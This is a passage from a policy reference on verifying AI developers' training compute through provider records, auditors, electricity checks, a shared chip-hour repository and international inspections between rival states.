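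Sending records across borders is harder to defend. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. American providers that had to report on European customers to the US government could face similar challenges. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might instead report to the allied government of the country where the customer is based, which could then share some information with the United States.

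Howard has also argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in a few hands. Record-keeping could add to this concentration because large cloud companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties might strengthen the largest providers. The danger grows if the record-keeper can also switch off a customer's chips. Heim and colleagues want providers to have an enforcement role in some cases, but stress that it should remain separate from verification.

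The safest answer is to give the second record-keeper no power over access to chips. A verifier that found an unexplained break would refer it to a regulator, and the developer could contest the finding before anyone imposed a penalty. This only partly meets the objection, because once the records exist, a future government may want to use them for something else, such as choosing which companies to favour. A law could limit the permitted uses and require the verifier to delete the detailed entries after the period for appeals, but a later law could remove both protections.

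The arrangements proposed below for four common situations are this reference's own judgement. No published source sets them out in this form.

### An independent provider

If the provider has no significant stake in the developer and does not depend on it for much of its income, the provider should keep the second record, and an accredited auditor should compare that record with the developer's. The provider is the only outsider that sees every hour of compute it supplies. The auditor can examine the developer's projects without competing with the developer.

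The regulator should assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. Each firm should send its records directly to the auditor, and a provider that knowingly sends a false record should face a penalty that outweighs the value of keeping the customer. Officials would make surprise visits and handle unresolved discrepancies between the two sets of records.

EU law may not reach foreign providers. But a developer that sells its model in Europe already has duties under the AI Act, so a new rule could require it to authorise its providers to send their records to the auditor. If a provider refused, the developer would have to produce other evidence or use a different provider in future. A missing record would then count against the developer, unlike under a purely voluntary scheme.

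The developer should also be able to dispute the provider's figures, because a provider with a competing model might overstate the developer's compute hours to subject it to heavier regulation.

This arrangement should give a reliable upper limit on compute. If an upper limit is not enough, the provider is also the obvious source of power or network measurements.

### A developer that owns its chips

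This case has no independent provider, and an auditor cannot create one by comparing two logs from the same company. The best substitutes are the developer's other suppliers. Chip makers and server builders can confirm how many machines they delivered, and the electricity company can confirm how much power the site used.

Electricity records are useful because the supplier wants to be paid for every unit. Parshall's figures imply that an H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts with cooling, so a developer that declared 40,000 chips while running 50,000 would have to explain roughly 16 megawatts of extra demand. The comparison is rough because consumption varies with the workload and the weather, so it would miss a small hidden cluster but should reveal a large one. A site that generates its own electricity would need separate meters.

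A government inspectorate should lead these checks and could hire accredited auditors to help. Private auditors alone would have too little leverage over a company that controls all the evidence. A developer that wants to understate its compute would probably hide working chips, whereas the alleged Super Micro scheme used replicas to stand in for missing ones. Inspectors therefore have to search the whole building instead of checking serial numbers against a list.

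If a developer does not rent its chips from an independent provider, it would remain the only party with a record of what each chip did, even if the chip count were correct. Instruments add most in this case, and it is also where their installation most needs independent supervision. Until inspectors have instruments that work across large clusters, the evidence for these developers will be weaker than for those that rent from an independent provider, and a regulator should not treat the two groups' declarations as equally well supported.

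### A developer using several providers

No single provider's record can show a developer's total compute, so a neutral repository should collect records from every provider. The closest model is the European companies that match derivatives reports. Their experience suggests that shared formats and identifiers should be set up at the start. A compute repository would handle far less data, with perhaps dozens of firms reporting instead of 184,000.

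Every provider above a certain size should have to report, so that a developer cannot leave one off its list. Each developer would file its own record instead of leaving that to its providers.

Heim and colleagues warn that providers could raise antitrust problems by sharing details of customers' training runs directly with one another. A repository run or licensed by a public authority would avoid some of these problems, since providers would send it their records without seeing one another's.

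The repository could also give early warnings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a flag at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes at least 28 million H100 chip-hours using 16-bit numbers, so a flag at half that threshold could be set at 14 million chip-hours. A developer that rented 6 million from each of three providers would not reach that flag at any of them, but its total in the repository would be 18 million.

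Flags would be most useful for newcomers. A developer running 50,000 chips uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day and would trigger a flag in less than two weeks. For a company of that size, the repository is mainly useful for its total, which an auditor can compare with the developer's declared projects.

A repository contains only what firms send it, so it would not detect chips spread among small sites whose owners do not report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that even a regulator that finds one machine from such a network may be unable to prove that it was part of a larger training run. Investigators would have to find those machines, and they could use the repository to check whether a suspicious site had ever appeared in anyone's records.

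### An agreement between rival states

Matching ledgers are least useful in an agreement between governments that distrust each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit training compute, each would suspect that the other could tell its cloud providers and AI developers what to record. Both would have some grounds for suspicion. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to assist with intelligence work when the state directs them to, and Heim and colleagues note that the US government used a surveillance law in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

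Neither government is likely to accept an auditor licensed by the other, so the second record should come from an international inspectorate that includes inspectors from both sides. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the natural precedent. Its inspectors measure material themselves, and an AI inspectorate would need the same right to use its own instruments. However, nuclear inspectors who doubt a figure can weigh the plutonium again, whereas an AI inspectorate whose instruments failed for a week could never measure the compute used during that week.

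The network taps designed by Cankaya and colleagues suit this case because they do not rely on a processor that both sides must trust. They cover only the data centres where inspectors have installed them, and they are not designed to stop a country from using undeclared chips elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald draw a similar lesson from the nuclear agency's failure in Iraq, which they attribute partly to its heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities. An AI inspectorate would therefore need satellite images, intelligence reports and records of chip sales as well as readings from declared sites.

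*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least developed. It argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves signs, a standard it attributes to nuclear verification. This would make the engineering easier, but the two governments would still have to agree on what happens when an inspector finds signs of tampering.

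Among allies, a lighter arrangement may be enough. Heim and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and leaves enforcement to its members. They also discuss a "club" in which countries get access to the most advanced chips only if they adopt agreed oversight rules. A club gives members a reason to keep honest records, but it depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in chip manufacturing, because a rival that can make its own chips has little reason to join.

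Rival governments could begin by exchanging lists of large data centres and letting joint teams count the chips in them, much as inspectors for older arms agreements counted missiles. This would be simpler than measuring chip time. The counts would show the most that each known site could compute, and inspectors would gain practice before they had to interpret more complicated evidence.
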